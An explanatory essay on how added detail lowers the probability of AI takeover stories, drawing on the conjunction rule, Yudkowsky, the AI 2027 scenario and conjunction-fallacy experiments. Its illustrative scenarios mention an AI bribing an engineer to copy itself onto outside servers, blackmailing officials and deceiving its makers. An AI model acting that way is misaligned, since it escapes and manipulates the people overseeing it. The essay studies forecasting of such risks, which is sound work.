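# Added detail in AI takeover stories and its effect on probability estimates

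## What a burdensome detail is

AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. Many people have described how it might happen, some in fiction and some in serious forecasts, and researchers have asked experts and the public how likely it is. Each further thing that has to go as described makes it less likely that the whole account comes true, though this is easy to forget. A burdensome detail is one that lowers a story's probability in this way, even when it makes the story more convincing. The name comes from a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. The probability theory behind it is much older and uncontroversial, but people disagree about how much it should matter to someone who has just read a detailed takeover story and wants to know how worried to be.

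Take a story two sentences long:

> A company trains an AI system more capable than the people who supervise it. The system gains control over humanity's future against human wishes.

Here it is again with three details added:

> A Chinese company trains an AI system more capable than the people who supervise it. The system bribes an engineer to copy it onto outside servers, shuts down power grids on three continents, and gains control over humanity's future against human wishes.

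The first story is likelier than the second, and seeing why requires no knowledge of AI. Every future in which the second comes true is also one in which the first does, but the first could come true without the second: the company might be American, the engineer might be honest, or the lights might stay on throughout. The second is still the better story. It includes where and how the events happen, and someone who found the first too vague to believe might find the second easy to picture.

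### The conjunction rule

A scenario, or story, describes a possible future. It has several conditions, each of which must hold for the scenario to count as having happened. For example, "the company is Chinese" is a condition of the longer story but not of the shorter one.

The joint probability of a scenario is the probability that all its conditions hold together. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true; mathematicians write P(B | A) for the probability of B given A. The two are connected by multiplication:

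P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose, for illustration, that the short story has a 10% chance of coming true, and that if it does, there is a 30% chance that the company is Chinese. The short story with that detail added then has a 3% chance of coming true.

Since P(B | A) can never be more than 1, the product can never be more than P(A). This is the conjunction rule: the probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability that either one of them is true. In symbols,

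P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, call the conjunction rule perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability. They derive it from the fact that the ways for A and B both to happen are a subset of the ways for A to happen, and a subset cannot be more probable than the set that contains it. The two probabilities are equal only when A without B has probability zero, so adding "the system runs on computers" to either story above does not lower its probability.

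The rule holds whether or not A and B are independent, as Tversky and Kahneman point out. A detail can make takeover more likely and still make the whole story less likely. An AI system that has bribed its way onto outside servers and switched off the power on three continents may well be more likely to take over than one that hasn't. But that is a conditional probability, the chance of takeover given the escape and the blackout, and the longer story needs the escape and the blackout to happen as well. If takeover has a 60% chance once they have happened, and they have a 1% chance of happening, the joint probability is 0.6%. A reader who reaches the end of the story has already accepted the escape and the blackout, and can easily come away with the 60% instead.

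### Yudkowsky's essay

Experiments have found that people often judge "A and B" more probable than A alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) considers what a person could do about it. Someone who sees the two claims side by side may notice that the longer one includes the shorter and correct the answer, but he regards this as a band-aid, because futurists do not normally print the shorter version of their story next to the longer one. The reader therefore needs a habit that works on a single claim with nothing to compare it to.

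The habit Yudkowsky proposes is partly emotional. He wants readers to notice the word "and", to "leap back from it" in shock at being asked to endorse two details at once, and to feel each detail as a burden. His essay opens with a line from Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Mikado* about corroborative detail that lends "artistic verisimilitude" to an unconvincing narrative. He thinks most people experience details in a forecast this way, as support for the story instead of as extra claims that need support.

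One of the experiments used the claim that President Reagan would provide federal support for unwed mothers and cut federal support to local governments. The first part sounds unlike Reagan, but the second sounds very like him. Yudkowsky says that people let the two "average out", when they should give each part an "absurdity", which is the negative logarithm of its probability, and add. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit halves the probability. He gives the local government cuts 1 bit (a probability of 1/2) and the support for unwed mothers 4 bits (1/16). Adding gives 5 bits, or 1/32, about 3%. Averaging gives 2.5 bits, about 18%, which violates the conjunction rule by making the pair almost three times as probable as the support for unwed mothers by itself.

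There is a wrinkle that the essay passes over. Adding is only correct if the second number is conditional on the first:

−log P(A and B) = −log P(A) + (−log P(B | A))

Reagan might have agreed to help unwed mothers as his side of a bargain over the cuts, in which case the help becomes less absurd once we assume the cuts. But even if he would only ever have helped them as part of that bargain, the absurdity of the help given the cuts falls from 4 bits to 3. Adding the 1 bit for the cuts brings the total to 4, the same as for helping unwed mothers alone. A good connection between two details can keep the second from adding any absurdity, but it can't make the two together less absurd than either one alone.

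The other half of Yudkowsky's advice is to take the story apart and ask of every piece, "How do we know this detail?" His example is a futurist who describes humanity's descent into a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules), in which China refuses to abide by an international control agreement and an arms race follows. How does the futurist know it will be China? There may be good reasons to expect some kind of arms race, but they don't establish which country will start it.

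Yudkowsky reports that the same thing happened in a conversation with someone who had fallen for a theory that universes replicate via black holes, because advanced civilisations make black holes, because universes evolve to make civilisations do it. Yudkowsky replied that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason at all than for that particular reason. The other man said "Oh." He had been treating arguments that universes replicate as arguments for the whole theory.

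This seems to me the most useful part of the essay, more so than the leaping back.

There is no reliable measure of how much an added detail should lower a probability. Yudkowsky suggests a factor of at least four, but he takes that figure from a single experiment with professional forecasters, and it doesn't carry over to other details. A detail that the rest of the story nearly guarantees should lower the probability by almost nothing. His closing warning that "there is no straw that lacks the power to break your back" is good advice about what attitude to take, but it is slightly wrong as mathematics, since some details don't lower the probability at all. A reader who took it literally could also talk himself out of believing anything by splitting it into enough conditions, an alleged error called the multiple-stage fallacy.

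### Outcome questions and scenario questions

Yudkowsky also suggests that thinking of details may sometimes improve an estimate. In that experiment, some forecasters judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and others judged the probability of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. He writes that those who judged only the suspension might have done better by thinking of possible reasons for it. The bare claim covers a suspension for *any* reason, but it is easy to read as a suspension for no reason.

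"AI takeover by 2100" is a bare claim of the same sort. It is an outcome question, meaning a question about an end state reached by any route. "AI takeover by 2100, starting at a Chinese company, by way of a bribed engineer and a blackout" is a scenario question, which is about the same end state reached by one described route. The scenario can never be more probable than the outcome, and it will usually be far less probable. If there were forty routes to takeover, no two of which could both happen, and each had a probability of 0.5%, the probability of takeover would be 20%.

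So we learn little about how likely AI takeover is when someone shows that a particular takeover story is very unlikely. We also learn little when someone makes a story feel likely, unless it still feels likely after we ask how each detail is known.

Yudkowsky has since faced this problem in a story of his own. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a story in which an AI called Sable causes human extinction. In an online supplement, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they concede that every detail in a story about the future is an opportunity for it to be wrong. They sketch other ways the story could start. Researchers might find a breakthrough in long-term memory, progress might stall for a decade until someone finds a better algorithm, or AI might spread through the economy without any breakthrough until it could cut humans out if it tried. Their defence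 is that almost all the routes lead to the same endpoint, so one can predict the endpoint without predicting the route.

The reasoning is valid, but it depends entirely on the claim that the routes converge, which one story can't establish. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and say that the arguments in the first part of the book have to make the case. They add that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing. A hundred stories would be better evidence if someone selected them fairly, which is hard when the same two people write them all.

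### Why tell stories at all

Leaving out detail makes a claim safer but less informative. Tversky and Kahneman compare two forecasts of inflation, one of 6–9% and one of 3–12%. The wider range is more likely to be right, but the narrower one may be more valuable. They suggest that a speaker who is unsure of the truth may want to weigh how informative a statement would be, if true, against the probability that it is true. A shape moving in the dark is more likely to be an animal than a dog, and more likely to be a dog than a beagle, but it may well be sensible to shout "dog".

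Abstract claims about AI are also hard to argue with. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, published a long scenario called *AI 2027* with one branch that ends in takeover. When it announced the project, the group said the whole point was to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions like doom or utopia. A dated sequence of events lets readers name the step they disagree with, which a word like "doom" doesn't. The group's *About Us* page offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

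Writing out the steps can also help the writer find problems. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, gives an example from the group's work on a later scenario, in which they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. While drafting it, they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added an earlier crash programme to build it. They might not have noticed the problem if they had written an essay in favour of "international cooperation" instead.

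The same piece also describes drawbacks of writing detailed scenarios. A writer who thinks there is a 38% chance that the government nationalises the AI companies still has to pick one outcome for the story, so the reader can't tell the confident parts from the guesses, or which details the conclusion depends on. It also warns that a writer who has worked out a scenario in great detail may overestimate its likelihood, because it is now easier to imagine than the alternatives nobody wrote out.

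It would be unfair to read these stories as bets on every detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote the earlier *What 2026 looks like* (2021) by imagining one year, assuming it had happened, and then imagining the next. Even if each of these conditional guesses is the best available, the whole chain can be very improbable. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the story was never a prediction that everything in it would happen. The AI Futures Project says that April 2027 is the last point in *AI 2027* that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. When the group runs role-playing exercises from that point, the AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't, and a few runs escalate to a world war.

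Officials who use scenarios for planning often decline to give probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for testing policies, including one in which misaligned AI systems pose severe risks, but treats estimating their likelihood as out of scope. The futures also overlap, and the real one may mix elements from each, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. This is a reasonable way to test a policy, but it doesn't tell a minister how much to spend on the misaligned AI scenario, and she will probably supply a probability of her own.

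How good that number would be depends on facts about people that the conjunction rule can't supply. The rule determines which of two stories is likelier, but not whether added detail raises or lowers the probabilities people actually give. Two people who both say "10%" may also have answered different questions, since one may have assumed a world without new regulation and the other a world with plenty of it. If both problems occur, the practical question is how to ask for the probability of a detailed takeover story so that the answer is meaningful.

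## What probability theory says about adding conditions

Most takeover stories have more than two conditions. The multiplication rule covers them too, because "A and B" is itself something that can be true or false, and so it can stand in the place of A. With a third condition, C:

P(A, B, C) = P(A and B) × P(C | A, B)

The commas mean "and". Replacing P(A and B) with P(A) × P(B | A) gives the chain rule:

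P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B)

Adding a fourth condition would require its probability given the first three, and so on to the end of the story. Kokotajlo follows the same procedure in prose when he writes year by year.

Multiplying P(A) × P(B) × P(C), without conditional probabilities, gives the probability that all three conditions hold only if they are independent, meaning that learning that some of them hold doesn't change the probability of the rest. Tversky and Kahneman mention a case where this fails: students in the upper half of their class in mathematics tend to be in the upper half in physics as well. Half the class is in the upper half for each subject, so multiplying the two probabilities gives 25% for being in the upper half in both. If 80% of the upper half in mathematics are also in the upper half in physics, the right answer is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. For being in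 the upper half in mathematics and the lower half in physics, the same method gives 25% again, but the right answer is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

The conditions of a takeover story often make each other more likely. For example, an AI system that does research better than its makers is also more likely to be able to deceive them. Ignoring this in a long chain can make the estimate far too low. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls the AI Futures Project's story a house of improbable longshots. He supposes that it needs eight of them, gives each a 5% chance (which he considers generous), assumes for simplicity that they are independent, and arrives at about 4 in 100 billion. If we keep his 5% for the first longshot but give each of the other seven a 50% chance once the ones before it have happened, the result is 0.04%, ten million times as large. The 50% is as invented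 as the 5%, and 0.04% is still small. But we shouldn't put much weight on an estimate that changes by a factor of ten million when we drop the assumption of independence.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 12% chance of AI takeover by 2050 and then reads a story that adds a date, a place and a means.

| Condition | Probability, given the conditions above it | Probability of the story so far | Bits added |
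|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over by 2050 | 0.12 | 12% | 3.06 |
| It happens before 2035 | 0.4 | 4.8% | 1.32 |
| It begins inside one company | 0.5 | 2.4% | 1.00 |
| The AI does it by blackmailing officials | 0.2 | 0.48% | 2.32 |

The full story has a probability of 0.48%, or about 1 in 208, which is a total of 7.70 bits. The probability of takeover by 2050 is still 12%, because the lower three rows only make the story more specific and provide no evidence against takeover by that date.

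Together, the three details add 4.64 bits, compared with 3.06 for the takeover. On these numbers, the details lower the story's probability more than the takeover does, even though none of them is outlandish. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about their own scenario in *Resources for Part II*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that each decision may seem plausible in isolation, but that it doesn't take many before the path as a whole becomes very unlikely. If ten decisions each have a 70% chance of being right, the whole path has a probability of under 3%.

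### What a detail costs

Adding a detail to a story doesn't lower its probability if the rest of the story implies the detail, and lowers it very little if the rest nearly implies it. For example, if an AI escapes from a company that believed it to be harmless, adding that the AI had behaved well in at least some of the company's tests barely lowers the story's probability. Adding that the company discovered the escape on a Tuesday lowers it much more, even though no reader would object to that detail. If all seven days are equally likely, the probability falls by a factor of seven, or 2.8 bits, which is nearly as much as the reduction from the takeover itself in the table above.

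Specifying names and means lowers a story's probability a lot because there are usually many alternatives. Specifying a date does too, even when the writer picks the most likely one. *AI 2027* puts its intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, in 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, lead author Kokotajlo's median for that event had moved to 2028 by the time of publication. The group kept the 2027 date because it was still his modal prediction, the single most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". A median of 2028 means that he gave the explosion less than a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027. By his own estimate, then, the date alone cut the story's probability by more than half, or more than one bit.

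How much a detail lowers a story's probability depends on what the story already contains. In the table, adding "before 2035" lowers the log probability by 1.32 bits, and then adding "inside one company" lowers it by another 1.00. Suppose we add them in the other order, and that 30% of all takeovers by 2050 would begin inside one company. That detail now lowers the log probability by 1.74 bits. The date then lowers it by only 0.58, because on these numbers takeovers that begin inside one company are more likely to happen before 2035. The total is 2.32 bits in either order. Which detail seems least plausible may therefore depend on the order, but the probability of the whole story does not.

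### Adding up the routes

Suppose we could list every possible takeover story, S₁ to Sₙ, so that no two could both come true and no way for takeover to happen was missing. Then

P(takeover) = P(S₁) + P(S₂) + … + P(Sₙ)

The worked example already contains a crude list of this kind:

- Takeover between 2035 and 2050: 7.2%
- Takeover before 2035 that doesn't begin inside one company: 2.4%
- Takeover before 2035 that begins inside one company but uses some other means: 1.92%
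- The full story: 0.48%

These add up to 12%. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people could always satisfy the conjunction rule by breaking every event into elementary possibilities that don't overlap, but that this isn't feasible in many practical situations. It isn't feasible for AI takeover, because nobody can list all the routes. Anyone can end the list with "some other means", but then has to estimate its probability.

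The probability of takeover depends little on any one story. Proof that the full story could not happen would lower it from 12% to 11.6%. Proof that no takeover could happen before 2035 would lower it to 7.6%, because that rules out three of the four entries instead of one. Proof that AI systems could never become capable enough to take over would lower it to zero. An objection to one condition in a takeover story therefore lowers the probability much more if other routes to takeover also need that condition. For this reason, Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI multiplies the probabilities of broad premises instead of the events of a particular story.

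Marcus makes objections of both kinds. He doubts that AI systems will soon acquire drives of their own or choose to enslave us, and those doubts apply to many takeover stories. But his calculation covers one dated chain of events, and he goes on to call the chance of the story's ending, in which human-like creatures bred by the AI replace us within a decade, "indistinguishable from zero". That ending could happen even if some of his eight longshots didn't. He says himself that the timeline moves back if one of them fails to arrive on time, and a story that runs late can still end in the same place.

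Whatever happens will have been very improbable when described in full. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect the real future to be full of messy details that would each be hard to believe in a story, and they call their own version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They ask the reader to imagine explaining social media, globalisation and obesity to people in 1925, most of whom had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator. A detailed story in which humanity keeps control of AI throughout the century is also very improbable, but in the worked example the probabilities of such stories still add up to 88% by 2050.

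A story that seems plausible can set a minimum for the probability of takeover. A reader who gives the story 0.48% has to give takeover at least 0.48%. Tversky and Kahneman list this among the proper uses of scenarios, along with stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible. As a comparison, they describe a story about how someone other than the defendant might have killed the victim. Such a story may be enough to give a jury reasonable doubt, and the defence doesn't have to show that it probably happened.

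They also warn that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If an AI has a ten-step plan for taking over, and each step has a 90% chance of working if the ones before it have worked, the plan has about a 35% chance of success. The plan is more likely to fail, but its success is much easier to write a story about and to believe, because it happens in only one way, while the failure could come at any of ten steps and is rather unlikely at each.

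Kokotajlo told Collier that writing out a possibility can change his mind about it in either direction. Sometimes every step makes sense, and sometimes he finds plot holes he can't fix. I think the plot holes are better evidence. Ten steps that all make sense may still have a small joint probability, and a good writer could probably produce a sensible-looking story of takeover whether or not takeover was likely. A reader who had thought takeover impossible could still learn something from the story, but she wouldn't learn how far above zero to raise her estimate.

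Adding up the probabilities of many separate stories also adds up the error in each estimate. Few people can tell 1% from 0.5% by introspection, but if a person assigns 1% to each of forty routes to takeover when the right figure is 0.5%, the total will be 40% instead of 20%.

### When a detail is news

Although adding a detail to a story never makes it more probable, reading the detail can give a person good reason to raise her estimates. Someone asked to say quickly whether 8,633 is prime may be quite unsure. If she is asked instead whether 8,633 equals 89 × 97, she can check in a minute, and then she will be certain of that and of the more general claim that 8,633 is not prime. The specific claim contains a clue, the two factors, that is missing from the general one. This doesn't violate the conjunction rule, because the clue makes her just as sure of the general claim.

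A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay defended the forecasters who thought a suspension of US–Soviet relations more likely when the question added an invasion of Poland, with an argument like this. Suppose that an invasion was the only reasonably likely cause of a suspension, that nobody would have thought of it unprompted, and that everyone could see it was quite likely once it was mentioned. Then the forecasters whose question mentioned Poland had information that the others lacked, and could rationally give a higher probability. The others would have failed to imagine the invasion, but neither group would have committed the conjunction fallacy.

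The argument is valid, but the commenter admitted to having stretched the example considerably to make it work. When the forecasters answered in July 1982, Poland had been under martial law for seven months, and professional forecasters had presumably heard that the Soviet Union might invade, so the question was at most a reminder. Tversky and Kahneman did find that mentioning a cause tends to raise estimates when the cause is fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind at once. We would expect this if the detail gave people new information, but also if they were simply responding to a better story.

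This defence requires the respondent to revise her earlier estimate. Suppose she puts AI takeover at 2%, reads a story whose route had never occurred to her, and puts the story at 3%. Both estimates may have been reasonable when she gave them, but her estimate for takeover must now rise to at least 3%. It should normally rise further, because the routes behind her original 2% are still possible. If they don't overlap with the new one, and she still finds them as likely as before, she should now say 5%.

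How far a respondent should raise her estimate after reading about a new route to AI takeover depends on what her first estimate covered. If she said 12%, she might have meant 9% for routes she could name and 3% for routes she hadn't thought of. If she gives the new route 1%, she can take that out of the 3%, and her total stays at 12%. Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to assign a probability to "something I haven't thought of". De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends such catch-all propositions and argues that becoming aware of a new possibility means learning to draw finer distinctions within what one already believed. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, observe that people apparently learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to have missed something. AI takeover looks like one of those situations, so a careful respondent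 would reserve some probability for routes she hasn't thought of.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2019) gives a rule for updating on evidence a person hadn't foreseen. Suppose a patient thinks he has disease A with probability 1/2, B with 1/4 or C with 1/4. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient had no probability for C2, so he can't condition on this news directly. Under Piermont's rule, he first extends his old probabilities to cover the variants and then conditions. He splits the 1/4 for C between them, say 1/8 each, removes C2, and divides the remaining probabilities by 7/8. This gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as likely as B, as it should be, since the doctor said nothing to favour either. However, the patient chose the equal split between C1 and C2, and the rule would have allowed others.

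If the doctor had mentioned the two variants without ruling either out, the probability of C would have stayed at 1/4. By the same reasoning, merely hearing of a new route to takeover should not change the probability of takeover, provided the old estimate covered every route. A change requires evidence. Suppose a story depends on an AI renting computing power anonymously, and a respondent who puts takeover at 2% has never wondered whether that is possible. She estimates a 30% chance that it is, and a 1.5% chance that it is possible *and* AI takes over. She then looks into it and finds that it is possible. That finding, rather than the story itself, raises her estimate for takeover to 1.5% divided by 30%, or 5%.

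In a case like this, Piermont's rule hardly restricts the answer. The reader's old beliefs distinguished only between takeover and no takeover, and the news rules out part of each, so almost any new estimate is consistent with some way of extending those beliefs. Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift. A reader can't use the mathematics to determine whether she has overreacted to a truly new consideration. She has to judge that from what she knows about computers, companies and governments.

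In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) go much further than the commenter did. They argue that people in ordinary life expect to learn from events, and so judge an event's likelihood by how much it would surprise them. Four heads in a row make us wonder whether the coin is fair, but the sequence looks more ordinary if two tails follow. The longer sequence is less surprising even though it contains the shorter one, and they prove that their measure of "subjective likelihood" can break the conjunction rule in this way.

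This may well describe what people do. An announcement that AI has taken over might be more surprising without an explanation than with one. But this doesn't justify the probabilities people give, because surprise is not the same as probability. Four heads still come up more often than four heads followed by two tails, and the proof relies on the shorter sequence being more probable. Maguire and colleagues are also wrong to say that classical probability assumes independent outcomes and so has no room for learning. It represents learning with conditional probabilities.

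A simple way to check the new-information defence for an individual reader is to ask her how likely takeover is in general after she has read the story. If she has learned of a new route to takeover, her estimates for the story and for takeover in general can both go up. If she gives the story 3% and still gives takeover 2%, new information can't account for her answers.

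## Experiments on adding a condition to a prediction

For their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave dozens of probability problems to more than 3,000 people, including students, doctors and professional forecasters. They found that adding a condition to a claim often raises the probability people give it. Other psychologists have replicated this many times, but they still disagree about why it happens and how often it is a mistake.

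### Linda

The best-known problem is about a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller.

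Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this answer breaks the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman then tried a series of what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make students obey it. They showed 58 students two arguments. One was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, because some bank tellers aren't feminists and she could be one of those. The other was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The argument from resemblance convinced 65% of them. They asked another 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% still picked the feminist bank teller. The only group in which most people got the problem right was 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, and 36% of them still got it wrong.

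The personality sketch seems to cause the error. When Tversky and Kahneman left it out and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the feminist bank teller as less probable than the bank teller. Many students also accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract without seeing that it determined the answer. One conceded that the rule was valid, then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

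### Forecasts with a cause added

The experiment closest to an AI forecast, which Yudkowsky discusses, took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of US–Soviet diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of both such a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. Participants chose from nine answers, ranging from "less than .01%" to "50% or more".

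The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they affect ordinary averages.) Forecasters thus gave the longer story more than three times the probability of the shorter one. The difference was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, where the average was 0.22% when the question mentioned only the fall and 0.36% when it added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that forecasters who read only about the fall thought of a price rise anyway.

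Adding a motive can have the same effect as adding a cause. Another 171 students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked several possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. For half of them, one possibility was that he had killed an employee. For the rest, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with 50% in the group given the motive. He might have killed the employee for some other reason, such as revenge, so the motive can only make the claim less probable. Takeover stories usually include a motive too, since readers want to know why the AI would do it.

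Tversky and Kahneman think that added causes mislead people because it is more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. A reader who did this in the first section's example would give the story a probability close to 60% instead of 0.6%. To test the idea, the researchers asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher for 65% of the students, who put it at 45% on average. When the researchers asked other students what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, the average answer was 59%. So the students who made the error hadn't simply answered that question instead, but the conditional probability may have raised their answers.

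### A bet on dice

The effect doesn't depend on a story or on the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman told 260 students about a die with four green faces and two red ones, which someone would roll 20 times. The students had to choose one of three sequences, and would win $25 if it appeared on successive rolls:

- RGRRR
- GRGRRR
- GRRRRR

GRGRRR is RGRRR with an extra green at the start, so it can't appear unless RGRRR appears too. The chance of a sequence starting on a given roll is 0.82% for RGRRR and 0.55% for GRGRRR. But 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on GRGRRR, as did 62% of those who only imagined the bet. GRGRRR has a larger share of greens than RGRRR, so it looks more like what this die would produce.

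The dice problem was easier to explain than the Linda problem. When the researchers showed 88 other students an argument for each answer, 76% accepted the argument for the correct answer.

### One version or both

Everyone who bet on the dice saw both sequences, but each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question. Tversky and Kahneman expected this to make a large difference, because they thought people who saw both versions would notice that one included the other and correct themselves.

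Tversky and Kahneman used a longer form of the Linda problem, in which people ranked a list of statements about her, most of them irrelevant. Some lists contained both "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller", and others only one of the two. The rankings were about the same either way. Even doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", whether they saw one statement or both. Training in statistics helped only when people rated the two statements side by side on a scale. It seems to help people overrule their first impression when they see the conflict, but not to change the impression.

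Someone who reads an AI takeover story is usually in the position of the Istanbul forecasters. She may give the story a probability of 3% when she would have given takeover in general 2%, and she won't notice the inconsistency because nobody has asked her for the second estimate. Other people couldn't detect the error from the 3% alone either. Tversky and Kahneman write that even a sophisticated judge would find it very difficult to ensure that an event never seems less probable to her than a more specific version of it.

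However, experiments in which each person sees only one version compare averages from different people, so they can't show that any one person holds inconsistent beliefs. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, writing in Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, calls such designs "strange animals" that can lead to absurd conclusions. He cites a paper by Michael Birnbaum on how to show by this method that 9 is greater than 221. People who see only the 9 presumably compare it with other small numbers, and people who see only the 221 compare it with other three-digit numbers. Something similar could have happened in Istanbul if forecasters used "0.1%" loosely to mean "very unlikely for this kind of event". But an official who asks one expert about one story will get that same loosely meant number and have nothing to correct it with.

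### Did people misunderstand the question?

A common objection is that the students understood the Linda problem differently from the researchers. When "bank teller" appears beside "bank teller and feminist", it is natural to assume it means a bank teller who isn't a feminist. On that reading, Linda may well be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a non-feminist one, and the students made no mistake.

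Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people took the shorter statement, that Linda was a bank teller, to mean that she was not a feminist. They reworded it to say that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist. The share of students who rated the feminist bank teller as more likely fell, but only to 57%. They also had doctors rank a patient's possible symptoms, then asked whether the doctors had assumed that each symptom was the only one the patient had. Of the 62 who answered, 60 said no. These doctors had broken the conjunction rule in 91% of cases on average.

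A more direct test is to add "bank teller and not a feminist" to the list. People then have little reason to read plain "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", because the list would contain the same option twice. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson used this method in *The conjunction fallacy* (2004). In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, the same researchers had people bet on future events and reminded them that a bet on a pair pays only if both events happen. They still found frequent violations of the conjunction rule.

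Reviewers disagree about how much of the effect remains once misunderstandings are removed. Katya Tentori, in the review *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, accepts that misunderstandings inflated the original rates, but concludes that a suitable problem can still produce the error in more than half of judgements. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), the computer scientist Fintan Costello and the physicist Paul Watts put the range at 10% to 50% in experiments of this kind. They had a reason to prefer the lower figures, since the theory they were defending couldn't account for rates above 50%. On either estimate, misunderstanding explains only part of the Linda result.

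The possibility that people read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion" explains even less of the result in Istanbul. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" that way.

### Counting people instead of judging probabilities

Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer raised a different objection, that "probable" can mean "plausible" or "believable" in ordinary speech. They asked people to imagine 200 women like Linda and to estimate how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. When each person answered both questions, the violations disappeared. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar but smaller effect in their health survey, where asking about "100 participants" instead of percentages reduced the error rate from 65% to 25%.

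Kahneman and Tversky replied that counting helps people see that one group contains the other only if they are shown both. When they gave each person just one version, the average estimate was again higher for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers. Hertwig answered that "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean everyone in either group, just as someone who invites "friends and colleagues" invites both. In his experiment in Munich, students made estimates about 1,000 women like Linda. They put the number of bank tellers at 132. For "bank tellers and active feminists" the figure rose to 337, but it was only 125 when the description used "who are" instead of "and".

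Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. Some also made estimates for other, irrelevant categories, known as filler items, such as high school teachers. The average estimates were:

| Description | One filler item | No filler items | Five filler items |
|---|---|---|---|
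| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined to "feminists" by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Joined by "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |

Neither man had predicted these results. The effect appeared with filler items even when the wording was clear, which counts against Hertwig's explanation. It disappeared for the clear wordings when there were no filler items, which Kahneman says completely surprised him. He suggests that people who see a single item pay close attention to its wording, while people who compare several go by an overall impression. Hertwig points out that the choice of filler items can create or remove the effect. For example, in the condition with five filler items, the estimate for bank tellers fell while the estimate for "and are" barely changed.

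A later replication of this work had mixed results, according to *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a page in FORRT's replication database. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, found the effect for Linda but not for James, another character from the 2001 experiments. It found no support for the idea that an ambiguous "and" causes the effect.

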